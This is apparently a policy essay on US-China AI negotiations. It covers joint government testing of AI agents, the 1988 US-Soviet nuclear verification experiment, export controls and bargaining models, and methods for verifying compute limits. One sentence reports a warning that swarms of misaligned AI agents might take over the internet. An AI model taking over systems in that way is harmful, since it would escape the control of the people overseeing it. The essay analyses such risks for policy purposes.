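Governments have run joint tests of AI models, but neither the United States nor China has announced one that involved both countries. In the closest American example, the US and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

A larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run several testing exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one in which government testers from Singapore, Japan, Britain and other countries examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and looked at fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of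 sensitive information. Neither the United States nor China appears on the published lists of participants for these two exercises.

Singapore and South Korea then ran a smaller test of how agents leak data during routine work. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, they wanted more realistic tasks partly because human and automated graders had disagreed in the earlier exercise. Both countries also said they learned how to run a test with a partner. This kind of practical experience is probably the best argument for starting small. If even friendly governments have to work out what counts as a failure, the United States and China would be unwise to try it for the first time during a crisis.

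However, those tests involved countries that mostly get on well. Anthropic and OpenAI may be a better comparison because they compete directly. In 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A similar arrangement between an American and a Chinese laboratory would presumably be harder to reach, since Anthropic and OpenAI answer to the same government and the models were already on sale.

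Academics have found cooperation much easier. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. But universities do not hold the most powerful models or most of the secrets. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls for more technical experts in unofficial talks and a leading role for American national laboratories. Camp and Bachman wrote it for one of those laboratories, Sandia, so they have an interest in the recommendation, but Sandia has relevant experience because its staff took part in the best-known joint experiment on verification.

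### The nuclear experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both promised to comply, but the US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the 1980s. During that decade, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. Each side measured the other's explosions from far away, using the vibrations they sent through the ground.

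Those accusations rested on a poor correction for geology, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. American analysts knew this but applied only about half the correction the data suggested.

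President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The method requires foreigners to work at a secret test site. The Soviets preferred to keep measuring vibrations.

The two governments agreed to try both methods on the same explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams measured the power of each explosion at the site, compared those readings with measurements of the vibrations, and exchanged the data. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that each side had already given the other rock samples and the details of five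 earlier tests, which allowed both to correct their long-distance measurements. An American official said his side had never before seen a Soviet figure for the size of a test.

Both sides used rules and inspections to protect their secrets. The rules ran to 105 pages, and signs near the cables warned of deadly force. Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. The Soviet team shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that could have recorded classified details of the American bomb, which the rules forbade. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on the experiment, recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) thinking that the Soviets had sent them only to show off their technology. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy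 Wade* (2004).

The White House declared CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive on the day of the second explosion (Reagan Library, 1988). The negotiators did not finish the procedures until 1990, partly because engineers from both sides had to design devices to stop the cables from picking up secrets. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and in 1992 Soviet-trained scientists measured one of the last American underground tests. American and Russian weapons laboratories went on to run physics experiments together and to secure Russian nuclear material.

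Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, considered the personal contact with American physicists more important than the measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The friendships outlasted the political support, and according to the centre's *Lab-to-Lab*, neither government publicly marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary in 2018.

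Van der Vink and Paine take a much less favourable view. They cite press reports that CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic reading was 140. The difference is within CORRTEX's margin of error, so it is not evidence of a violation. It does suggest that the seismic method, which Washington had dismissed, worked about as well as CORRTEX.

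They also argue that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX to put off a complete ban on nuclear tests. The method works only when a country announces a test and lets foreigners prepare the site, so it cannot detect a secret one. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because years of work on CORRTEX would delay demands for a ban. Both authors worked for organisations that had installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in seismic monitoring, the rival method. But the official's account supports their argument, and they still thought that getting countries to accept inspectors at test sites would help to verify a complete ban later.

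### Whether shared knowledge prepares for verification

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest the 1988 experiment as inspiration for making AI commitments verifiable, probably by tracking compute. They do not describe an AI version, but an American company could, for example, train a small model without revealing how much compute it used. American and Chinese teams would each estimate the amount with their own equipment, compare their answers with the true figure, and repeat the exercise in a Chinese data centre. Both governments would learn how accurate the equipment was and how many secrets it had exposed.

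In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on a limit, so they knew what their instruments had to measure. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on one, and a test of ways to count chips would be of little use if they later decided to restrict something else. Covert projects would also be harder to detect, because seismic stations around the world can pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, but a hidden training run gives no such signal. An experiment in an open data centre would show only how well inspectors can measure what a country has chosen to declare, a weakness it would share with CORRTEX.

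A government could take part sincerely in every exchange of safety knowledge in this package and still train any model it liked, because there would be no limit to verify. Leaders could also use the dialogue to deflect calls for limits, much as critics said the Reagan administration had used verification research.

Supporters can reply that verification will take years to develop, so the two countries should start before they need it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments are more likely to trust equipment they have helped to develop. They recognise that a partner might hide a way to fake compliance in the equipment, so they suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults. They also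 see the Open Skies Treaty as a useful precedent, since it let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Engineers could similarly build equipment that confirms only what a treaty requires, such as the amount of compute a training run used.

The reply is strong for joint research on verification itself, which could give negotiators measured error rates for inspections that they would otherwise have to guess, and could reduce the access that inspectors need. But it is weak for most of what Singer, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Knowing how to test a model for biological dangers would help a government regulate such models, and might help the two countries agree on which ones to restrict, but it would not help an inspector find undeclared chips or a concealed training run.

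Sheehan's approach could still include verification research, since each country has its own reasons to want reliable equipment before it considers any treaty. But this research was not on the agenda that Bessent described in November 2026.

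## Tightening export controls before negotiating

Some Americans want Washington to tighten its export controls and widen its lead in AI before negotiating with China. They think Beijing will not accept real limits on AI while it expects to catch up. McGuire makes the fullest case for this approach.

### McGuire's three options

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some interests. A terrorist group that used AI to build a biological weapon could harm both countries, and they will eventually need to cooperate to deal with that danger. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. As long as they believe they can close the gap and do not fear punishment for cheating, he expects them to refuse any limit that would hold them back, or to sign one and break it.

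McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing then kept its promises and did not use its new models against the United States. It could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to push the two countries to negotiate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed Washington and Moscow. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every gap in the controls so that the US lead kept growing. McGuire thinks only maximum pressure is responsible, because the first option relies on Chinese goodwill and the second on a catastrophe.

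Washington could still hold talks under maximum pressure, but only about safety. McGuire does not expect talks alone to change Beijing's position, though they might build relationships that would help later. He expects Beijing to change its position once Chinese leaders see a wide and growing gap between Chinese and American AI and feel threatened by it. China would then value even modest restraints on American laboratories, but would have little to offer in return. McGuire also expects China to comply with any resulting deal, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

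Much of this argument is persuasive. Any government that expected to catch up soon would dislike a limit that kept it in second place, so the argument does not depend on Chinese leaders being unusually dishonest. Tighter controls would also reduce what a hidden violation could achieve, because a covert project needs chips. They would have some value even if negotiations failed, since Washington would still have its lead, whereas it could not recover chips it had delivered as part of a bargain.

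McGuire's list of options is less convincing. He presents looser controls only as a way of letting China catch up, and does not consider a limited sale that Washington would release in stages as inspections went well. He also writes that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verification. McGuire does not explain how better AI models would help to find a hidden data centre.

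### How far the lead could grow

McGuire puts the American lead over China at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He would stop Chinese companies from buying American chips legally, renting them, smuggling them, and using American technology to make their own, all of which they do now. He gives no calculation for the longer figures. He writes that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold advantage, an 18-month lead is about 23-fold, and a 24-month lead is 64-fold. There is no single scale for AI capability, so these multiples give only a sense of how quickly the stakes would rise.

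Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also start from an American lead of eight months and think it could exceed two years. They estimate that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage in compute from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. They cite an industry estimate that preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, would add about seven months. They also recommend protecting model weights better, so that a thief could not wipe out the lead.

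At best, those figures barely reach the total. Eight months plus seven is 15, so the controls would have to add more than nine months to take the lead past two years, which is a lot for "several". Stopping distillation also depends heavily on what American AI companies do to protect their models. Export controls help a little with this, because a small Chinese model learns less from a large American one.

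A lead also takes time to build. The American lead, measured by how long Chinese models take to match American ones, can grow by at most one month each month, even if Chinese progress stops completely. Extending it from eight months to 18 would therefore take at least ten months, and extending it to 24 would take at least 16. If the controls only halved the speed at which China followed, these extensions would take 20 and 32 months.

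In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. If he is even roughly right, a government that waited for a two-year lead before negotiating could miss the period when limits would help most.

Fist and colleagues call even a two-year lead fragile. Someone could steal the best model's weights, and the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year. Chinese companies would eventually reach the same abilities and face the same risks. Fist and colleagues want the larger lead partly for leverage in negotiations, but would prepare verification with China while building that lead. McGuire wants a dialogue too, but does not want Trump to aim for a safety agreement yet.

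### A lead to spend or a lead to bargain with

Amodei also wants to keep China behind the United States, although his two essays are mainly about slowing AI down. The September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", given that compliance is hard to verify. Amodei does not insist on that order.

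*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

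Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for American legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it deals only briefly with the objection that a slowdown would help China. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass three export control bills.

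Anthropic had argued for strict controls before. The company's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that by July 2026 Anthropic was urging tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a stated safety reason.

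Amodei wants the lead so that American companies can slow down and make their models safer without falling behind, while McGuire wants it to put pressure on Beijing. Washington cannot fully do both, because each month of the lead it uses for safety leaves one less month to bargain with. If the lead were long enough to make AI safe without China's help, Washington would have less need for an agreement.

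Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose something closer to a bargain. They think China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless both countries accept limits. China could avoid the throttling by agreeing, whereas McGuire would apply the pressure before negotiating and does not say which controls the United States would lift if China signed. If it lifted none, China would gain only the restraints on American laboratories, and might reasonably wonder how long a country that far ahead would keep to them.

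### The November rule and the bills before Congress

Remote access was one of the largest gaps in the controls. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has said that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that it accessed through cloud services.

The Commerce Department moved to close this gap with its rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule follows McGuire's advice more closely than the H200 licences did. It should do the most harm to laboratories that rent chips for training because they own too few. New models take months to develop, so it is too early to judge the effect from Chinese companies' releases.

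Congress may go further. Three bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law the restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It may matter most in the long run, because a country that can't buy the machines will struggle to replace the chips.

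Many US equipment controls now apply to named Chinese companies, and Chinese buyers can evade them by using front companies or reorganising. FAI's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that countrywide controls would end this evasion. The bill would cover all immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits. Fist and colleagues consider these machines the most important remaining gap in the controls. American diplomats would first ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. If that failed, the United States would impose them on foreign companies under a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology.

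Supporters of the package think a lot of restricted technology has got past the existing controls. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology reach China. If so, closing these gaps could slow China much more than the existing controls have.

The bills could make a later bargain harder, though. A president can usually relax a regulation as part of a deal, but needs a waiver or a vote in Congress to relax a law. On the other hand, after Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200, Chinese officials may take a control more seriously if they cannot expect the president to trade it away. The most useful law for bargaining would probably keep the controls in place until China accepted particular limits, but that is a different aim from denying China the technology indefinitely.

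### What a larger lead does to the bargain

Kokotajlo wrote in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that, in general, the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the side in front. McGuire relies on the point about the side that is behind. But both governments have to agree, and controls that made Beijing more interested in a deal could make Washington less interested.

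For this reason, Marsh is unsure whether measures like export controls help (*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog). A stronger American position makes racing less attractive to China but more attractive to the United States, and it can make each country more afraid of the other. Marsh thinks pressure may help if the United States badly wants an agreement and China is stalling, but may do harm if both already lean towards one.

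A numerical example shows when each effect matters. Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, but both governments see a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. An agreement would remove that risk and could divide the prize in any proportion. If both governments think the United States has a 65 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, then racing is worth 52 to the United States and 28 to China. Both would prefer an agreement to racing if it gave the United States between 52 and 72 and China the rest, so those terms are the bargaining range.

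If tighter controls raise the American chance of winning to 90 percent, and both governments recognise this, racing is worth 72 to Washington and 8 to Beijing. The bargaining range then runs from 72 to 92 for the United States. China would have to accept worse terms, but the range is no wider than before.

Pressure could still lead to an agreement if Beijing is overconfident. If each government thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 52, and no division will satisfy both. If the controls cut Beijing's estimate to 40 percent, Beijing would accept 32, and an agreement becomes possible. But if Washington's confidence rises to 85 percent at the same time, it wants at least 68, and the room for agreement disappears again.

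McGuire's strategy therefore works best if tighter controls lower Chinese confidence by more than they raise American confidence. American politics in 2026 gives only limited reason to expect the strategy to work. Trump hesitated over guardrails because he feared losing America's lead, and a longer lead might ease that fear. But Bessent has described the lead as a defence in itself, and an official who thinks that way may see little reason to bargain once it has grown.

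### How China has responded to pressure

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its AI in return. McGuire can answer that the controls had too many gaps to change Beijing's position. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he could blame any failure on insufficient pressure.

China has tried to free itself from American suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the controls, cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and Beijing's retaliatory bans on exports of critical minerals. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy H200s is consistent with this. FAI considers the Chinese effort serious but still far behind. Both accounts can be accurate, since a country can be determined to catch up and still fail,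 but McGuire's argument depends on whether Huawei succeeds.

Even partly successful controls would complicate verification. China would have fewer chips in total, but Washington would be unable to trace a larger share of them. American companies have sales records for the chips they make, while outsiders can only estimate Huawei's output. Marsh argues that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, because China is building its own supply and the world has more chips to find every year.

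Pressure also affects how Beijing interprets talk of safety. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while calling for measures to slow it down. China's foreign ministry also criticised the essay, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

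Yet Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue less than two weeks later, with the controls still in force. This counts against The Cairo Review's earlier argument that American policy would prevent progress on international safety rules, although the dialogue has produced no such rules.

China's nuclear policy is less favorable to McGuire's argument, because Beijing treats its smaller arsenal as a reason to refuse cuts and inspections. If Beijing reasons the same way about chips, maximum pressure could make it more willing to accept a cap on training runs but less willing to let anyone verify compliance.

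The Cold War offers some evidence for both views. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, which shows that a weaker power can accept limits. But the ban left out underground tests, largely because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the Soviet Union kept building missiles. It had roughly caught up by 1972, when the two countries agreed to the first caps on long-range missiles. McGuire himself attributes the 1963 agreements to the fright the crisis gave both countries, not to the American lead.

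A government that fears permanent defeat may also use force rather than accept a bad deal. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips, or either country might attack the other's data centres. These are guesses, since nobody has faced this situation, but the danger would be greatest if McGuire's policy succeeded and Chinese leaders concluded they could not catch up.

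Marsh would not wait for that point, and wants Washington to start planning now for a narrow agreement, whatever it decides about chips. Each country would tell the other about its AI progress and allow checks on its large data centres. This would not limit American development, and the inspectors would gain experience before they had a cap to enforce. But China would have to open its data centres while the export controls were still in place, and would get only the same access to American ones in return.

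## Whether payments or reciprocity can close the gap over undetected cheating

Chips, equal access and pressure are all ways to get China to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. None of them will work if the inspections Washington needs would hurt China more than the agreement could help it. Political scientists have studied this problem in the control of older weapons, and their work helps show when a payment could secure an agreement.

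### Why inspection can reassure one side and endanger the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement could save both the cost of an arms race. They think governments often refuse to let inspectors in because the inspectors would learn too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government that wants to prove its honesty can allow inspections.

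In their model, an agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating. It also has to protect the inspected state by keeping inspectors from learning so much that their own government would gain by abandoning the agreement and exploiting what it knows. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, may also see how to attack the base. If inspectors cannot detect cheating without learning such secrets, there may be no level of inspection that works, and the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

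The transparency requirement can be written as a formula. Suppose that a state which cheats for one period succeeds with probability λ, and that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Let k be the cost of the attempt and G the gain from succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. Let S be everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, all of which could go to rewarding compliance. If the future matters almost as much as the present, the state has no reason to cheat when:

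[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward the state would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With invented values of λ = 0.1, G = 50 and k = 1, the temptation is 4. If monitoring exposes one unfinished attempt in ten, the reward must be about 21 to deter cheating. If it exposes half of them, a reward of about 7 is enough. Better inspection and a larger reward can therefore substitute for each other, until the inspection itself becomes dangerous. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

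Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that fear of exposure is common. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They do not think Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

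China today is in a position similar to Britain's, because American officials could use a count of Chinese chips to make their export controls more effective whether or not the agreement lasted.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that the problem is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses, because verifying an agreement to limit it requires detecting one use without disclosing too much about the other, according to CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024). Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies their work to AI. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, whereas a fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon. A large data centre falls in between, because its power supply and cooling make it easy to see, but its chips may switch from serving a chatbot to serving an intelligence agency within a day.

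### A rule for when a government would accept

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A government should accept an agreement if

B − qL − E + T ≥ 0

where B is the benefit of the limits if everyone keeps to them, compared with having no agreement. The chance of serious undetected cheating by the other side is q, and L is the loss if that happens. E is the cost of being inspected, mainly in lost secrets, and T is the net payment, which is positive for the country that receives it and negative for the country that pays.

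Rearranging the rule gives a government's tolerance of undetected cheating, the highest q it will accept:

q ≤ (B − E + T) / L

A payment raises the tolerance of the government that receives it and lowers that of the government that pays.

The numbers in this example are invented. Both countries would undergo the same inspections, which could be light, with a 20 percent chance of missing serious cheating, or strict, with a 5 percent chance. The United States gains more than China from the limits but would lose much more from undetected cheating. China loses more from being inspected.

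| | Light inspection (q = 0.20) | Strict inspection (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (B = 6, L = 40, E = 0 or 1) | 6 − 8 − 0 = −2 | 6 − 2 − 1 = +3 |
| China (B = 4, L = 10, E = 1 or 5) | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 | 4 − 0.5 − 5 = −1.5 |

Without a payment there is no agreement, because Washington would reject light inspection and Beijing would reject strict inspection. Under strict inspection, the United States would gain 3 and China would lose 1.5, so a payment of between 1.5 and 3 from Washington to Beijing would leave neither worse off. No payment could make light inspection acceptable to both, because Washington would need at least 2 to accept it and Beijing would pay at most 1.

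Reciprocity alone does not close the gap in this example. Strict inspection of American data centres reduces China's expected loss from cheating from 2 to 0.5, a gain of 1.5, but China loses 4 more in secrecy. Even if the inspectors never missed anything, China would be at −1. Chinese inspectors might also learn useful things in American data centres, which would help compensate China. But much of that compensation would come from lost American secrecy, which would raise the American E, so it would help less than it appears to.

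If better equipment cut China's cost of strict inspection from 5 to 3, China would come out at +0.5 and need no payment. That possibility strengthens the case for joint research on verification.

A change in how Beijing sees the danger would have a similar effect. If a serious accident raised China's benefit from the limits from 4 to 6, China would accept strict inspection without a payment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says there would probably be no terms both sides could accept if China refused any agreement that preserved American superiority, but he points out that other agreements looked impossible until events made them urgent. Leadership changes and social unrest can also help make arms control possible, according to a summary of Vaynman's latest book in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. However, an accident might raise L as well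 as B, because both governments would see how powerful a hidden project could become.

### What changes when the payment is in chips

If Washington pays China 2 for accepting strict inspection, the United States is left with +1 and China with +0.5. Those figures probably hold if the payment is a tariff cut, because cheaper exports would do little for a covert project.

A payment that closes the gap in another form can reopen it when made in chips, because China could use the chips to cheat. If the shipment raises the American loss from undetected cheating from 40 to 50, the net US benefit is 6 − 2.5 − 1 − 2 = +0.5, and the agreement is still worthwhile. If the loss rises to 80, the net benefit is 6 − 4 − 1 − 2 = −1, and Washington should refuse. The break-even point is a loss of 60.

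Washington could improve the trade in two ways. It could offer something that matters more to Chinese companies than to a covert project, such as H20 chips or rented computing. Or it could offer chips that harm the United States less than they benefit China. If chips worth 2 to China harmed Washington by only 1, Washington would come out at +1.5, assuming a loss of 50. McGuire would presumably reply that chips of any real value to China would raise the loss by far more than that.

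Stricter inspection could also make up for the chips. At a loss of 80, the United States would accept the deal only if the chance of missing serious cheating fell below about 3.75 percent. But it would probably expose more of China's secrets, and China would then ask for a larger payment.

Better monitoring technology can have the same problem. Daley argues that AI systems that spot forbidden training runs will also get better at extracting secrets from the data inspectors collect. A long series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had a better system to analyse them. In the example, cutting the chance of missed cheating from 5 to 3 percent is worth 0.8 to the United States and 0.2 to China. If the improved monitoring exposes secrets worth more than 1 to the two countries together, there is less to divide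 than before.

Neither government has published its values for these quantities, and an official who wanted to block an agreement could always ask for a lower q. Daley gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than seismologists' calculations.

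### If China is the less tolerant side

The example assumes that the United States has more to fear from cheating, but China could easily have more to fear. If China has only about a tenth as much compute as the United States, a secret American project would start far ahead, and China might never recover. American companies also own most of the valuable secrets that inspectors might carry back to their own country.

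Swapping the two countries' numbers reverses the result. China would want strict inspection, at +3, and the United States would refuse it, at −1.5. The payment would have to go from Beijing to Washington, perhaps as secure supplies of rare earths. If Washington sent chips worth 2 instead, China would be at +5 and the United States at −3.5, before counting any extra danger from the chips.

Another possibility is that China both fears cheating more than the United States does and, as with nuclear weapons, dislikes inspection more. Suppose that under strict inspection China has B = 4, L = 40 and E = 5, while the United States has B = 6, L = 10 and E = 1. The deal is then worth −3 to China and +4.5 to the United States. A US payment to China of between 3 and 4.5 would make the deal worthwhile for both, but this is at least twice the minimum payment in the first example.

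Negotiators would need to know which government was resisting a deal, and why, before deciding who should pay. They would struggle to learn this from public statements, because a government that hopes to be paid has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of inspectors.

### What each stage of verification can show

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They could do the first job perfectly and still miss undeclared uses.

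A practical scheme would probably build up in four stages.

| Stage | What it reveals | What it could miss | Cost in secrecy | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Reported sites, chips and planned training runs | Anything the owner leaves out or misdescribes | Low to moderate | Ready |
| Site sensors | Whether a known site is active, and roughly how much work it does | Hidden sites, and the purpose of the work | Moderate, and it grows as data accumulate | Basic sensors exist, but not ones that rival states could rely on |
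| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are present, and how staff explain their work | Hidden sites, changes between visits, and past computing | High | Ready if governments consent |
| Checks on chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Chips outside the system, and faults in the checking equipment | Very high without safeguards, possibly lower with them | Prototypes and partial designs |

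Declarations alone do little to reassure a suspicious government, but later checks can test them. If a company declares 20,000 chips and inspectors count 25,000, the company has to explain the difference. Even with these checks, the scheme depends on trust. Friedman objects to calling Plan A "trustless" because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence.

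Site sensors would measure things like electricity use. If a data centre's declared jobs accounted for only part of the power it drew, inspectors would know to ask about the rest. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add sensors to existing sites, but suitable devices, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable ways to estimate the amount of computing from power readings all need more work.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan to build verification devices for an independent, government-funded institute to attack. One target, which gives an idea of the current standard, is to estimate an H100's computing from power readings with an error of no more than 10 percent. That would be progress, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10 percent error equals the output of 10,000 chips, so power readings alone could not rule out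 a large training run. Lucid sells this kind of technology, but it has agreed that negative results will be published too.

Inspections could begin at once, and they include interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work among the six largely independent ways to check an agreement. These methods need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which no foreign government can measure in advance.

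**Checks on chips** are the most ambitious. Some chips already have security features that could record what they run, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat such checks until the technology improves. Separate devices could monitor the data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler option of restricting how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code, so China might find this easier to accept than having foreigners re-run its training jobs.

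The estimated wait for this equipment has barely shortened since 2024. In November of that year, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one promising device in under two years. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten still put the technology for Plan A one or two years away. Progress depends on how much money and effort governments put in. They have put in only a modest amount so far, and the equipment might be closer to ready if the work had started in earnest in 2024.

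MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would need no new chips and that engineers could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf parts. The system would check a random sample of records that the data centre had committed to in advance, so inspectors would not need to repeat all the work. In this design, confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The remaining danger is that monitoring equipment leaks secrets through small physical signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that the cost of components should not be an obstacle to blocking those leaks.

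But even this design needs guards and inspectors to make sure the devices are properly installed and nobody has tampered with them. Checks on chips therefore cannot replace foreign inspectors, though they could reduce what the inspectors need to see. Beijing would still object on grounds of sovereignty.

The equipment will also produce false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman leave out of their model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It proposes testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that would eventually establish whether the cause was an error or malice. An innocent country would have to reveal some secrets at each step, so a high rate of false alarms would raise E for both countries even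 if neither cheated.

Better sensors cannot close some gaps. Daley distinguishes a hidden cluster, which inspectors have to detect, from work divided among companies or countries, which they have to add up correctly. Inspectors also cannot help when more efficient training makes a cap out of date, because the governments then have to change it.

### Whether 98.5 percent is enough

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten applies this figure first to all chips and then to China's, and the difference affects how much China could cheat. If China has 8 percent of the world's compute, hiding 1.5 percent of the world total would mean hiding almost a fifth of its own chips. Hiding 1.5 percent of its own chips would give it less than a tenth as much compute to cheat with.

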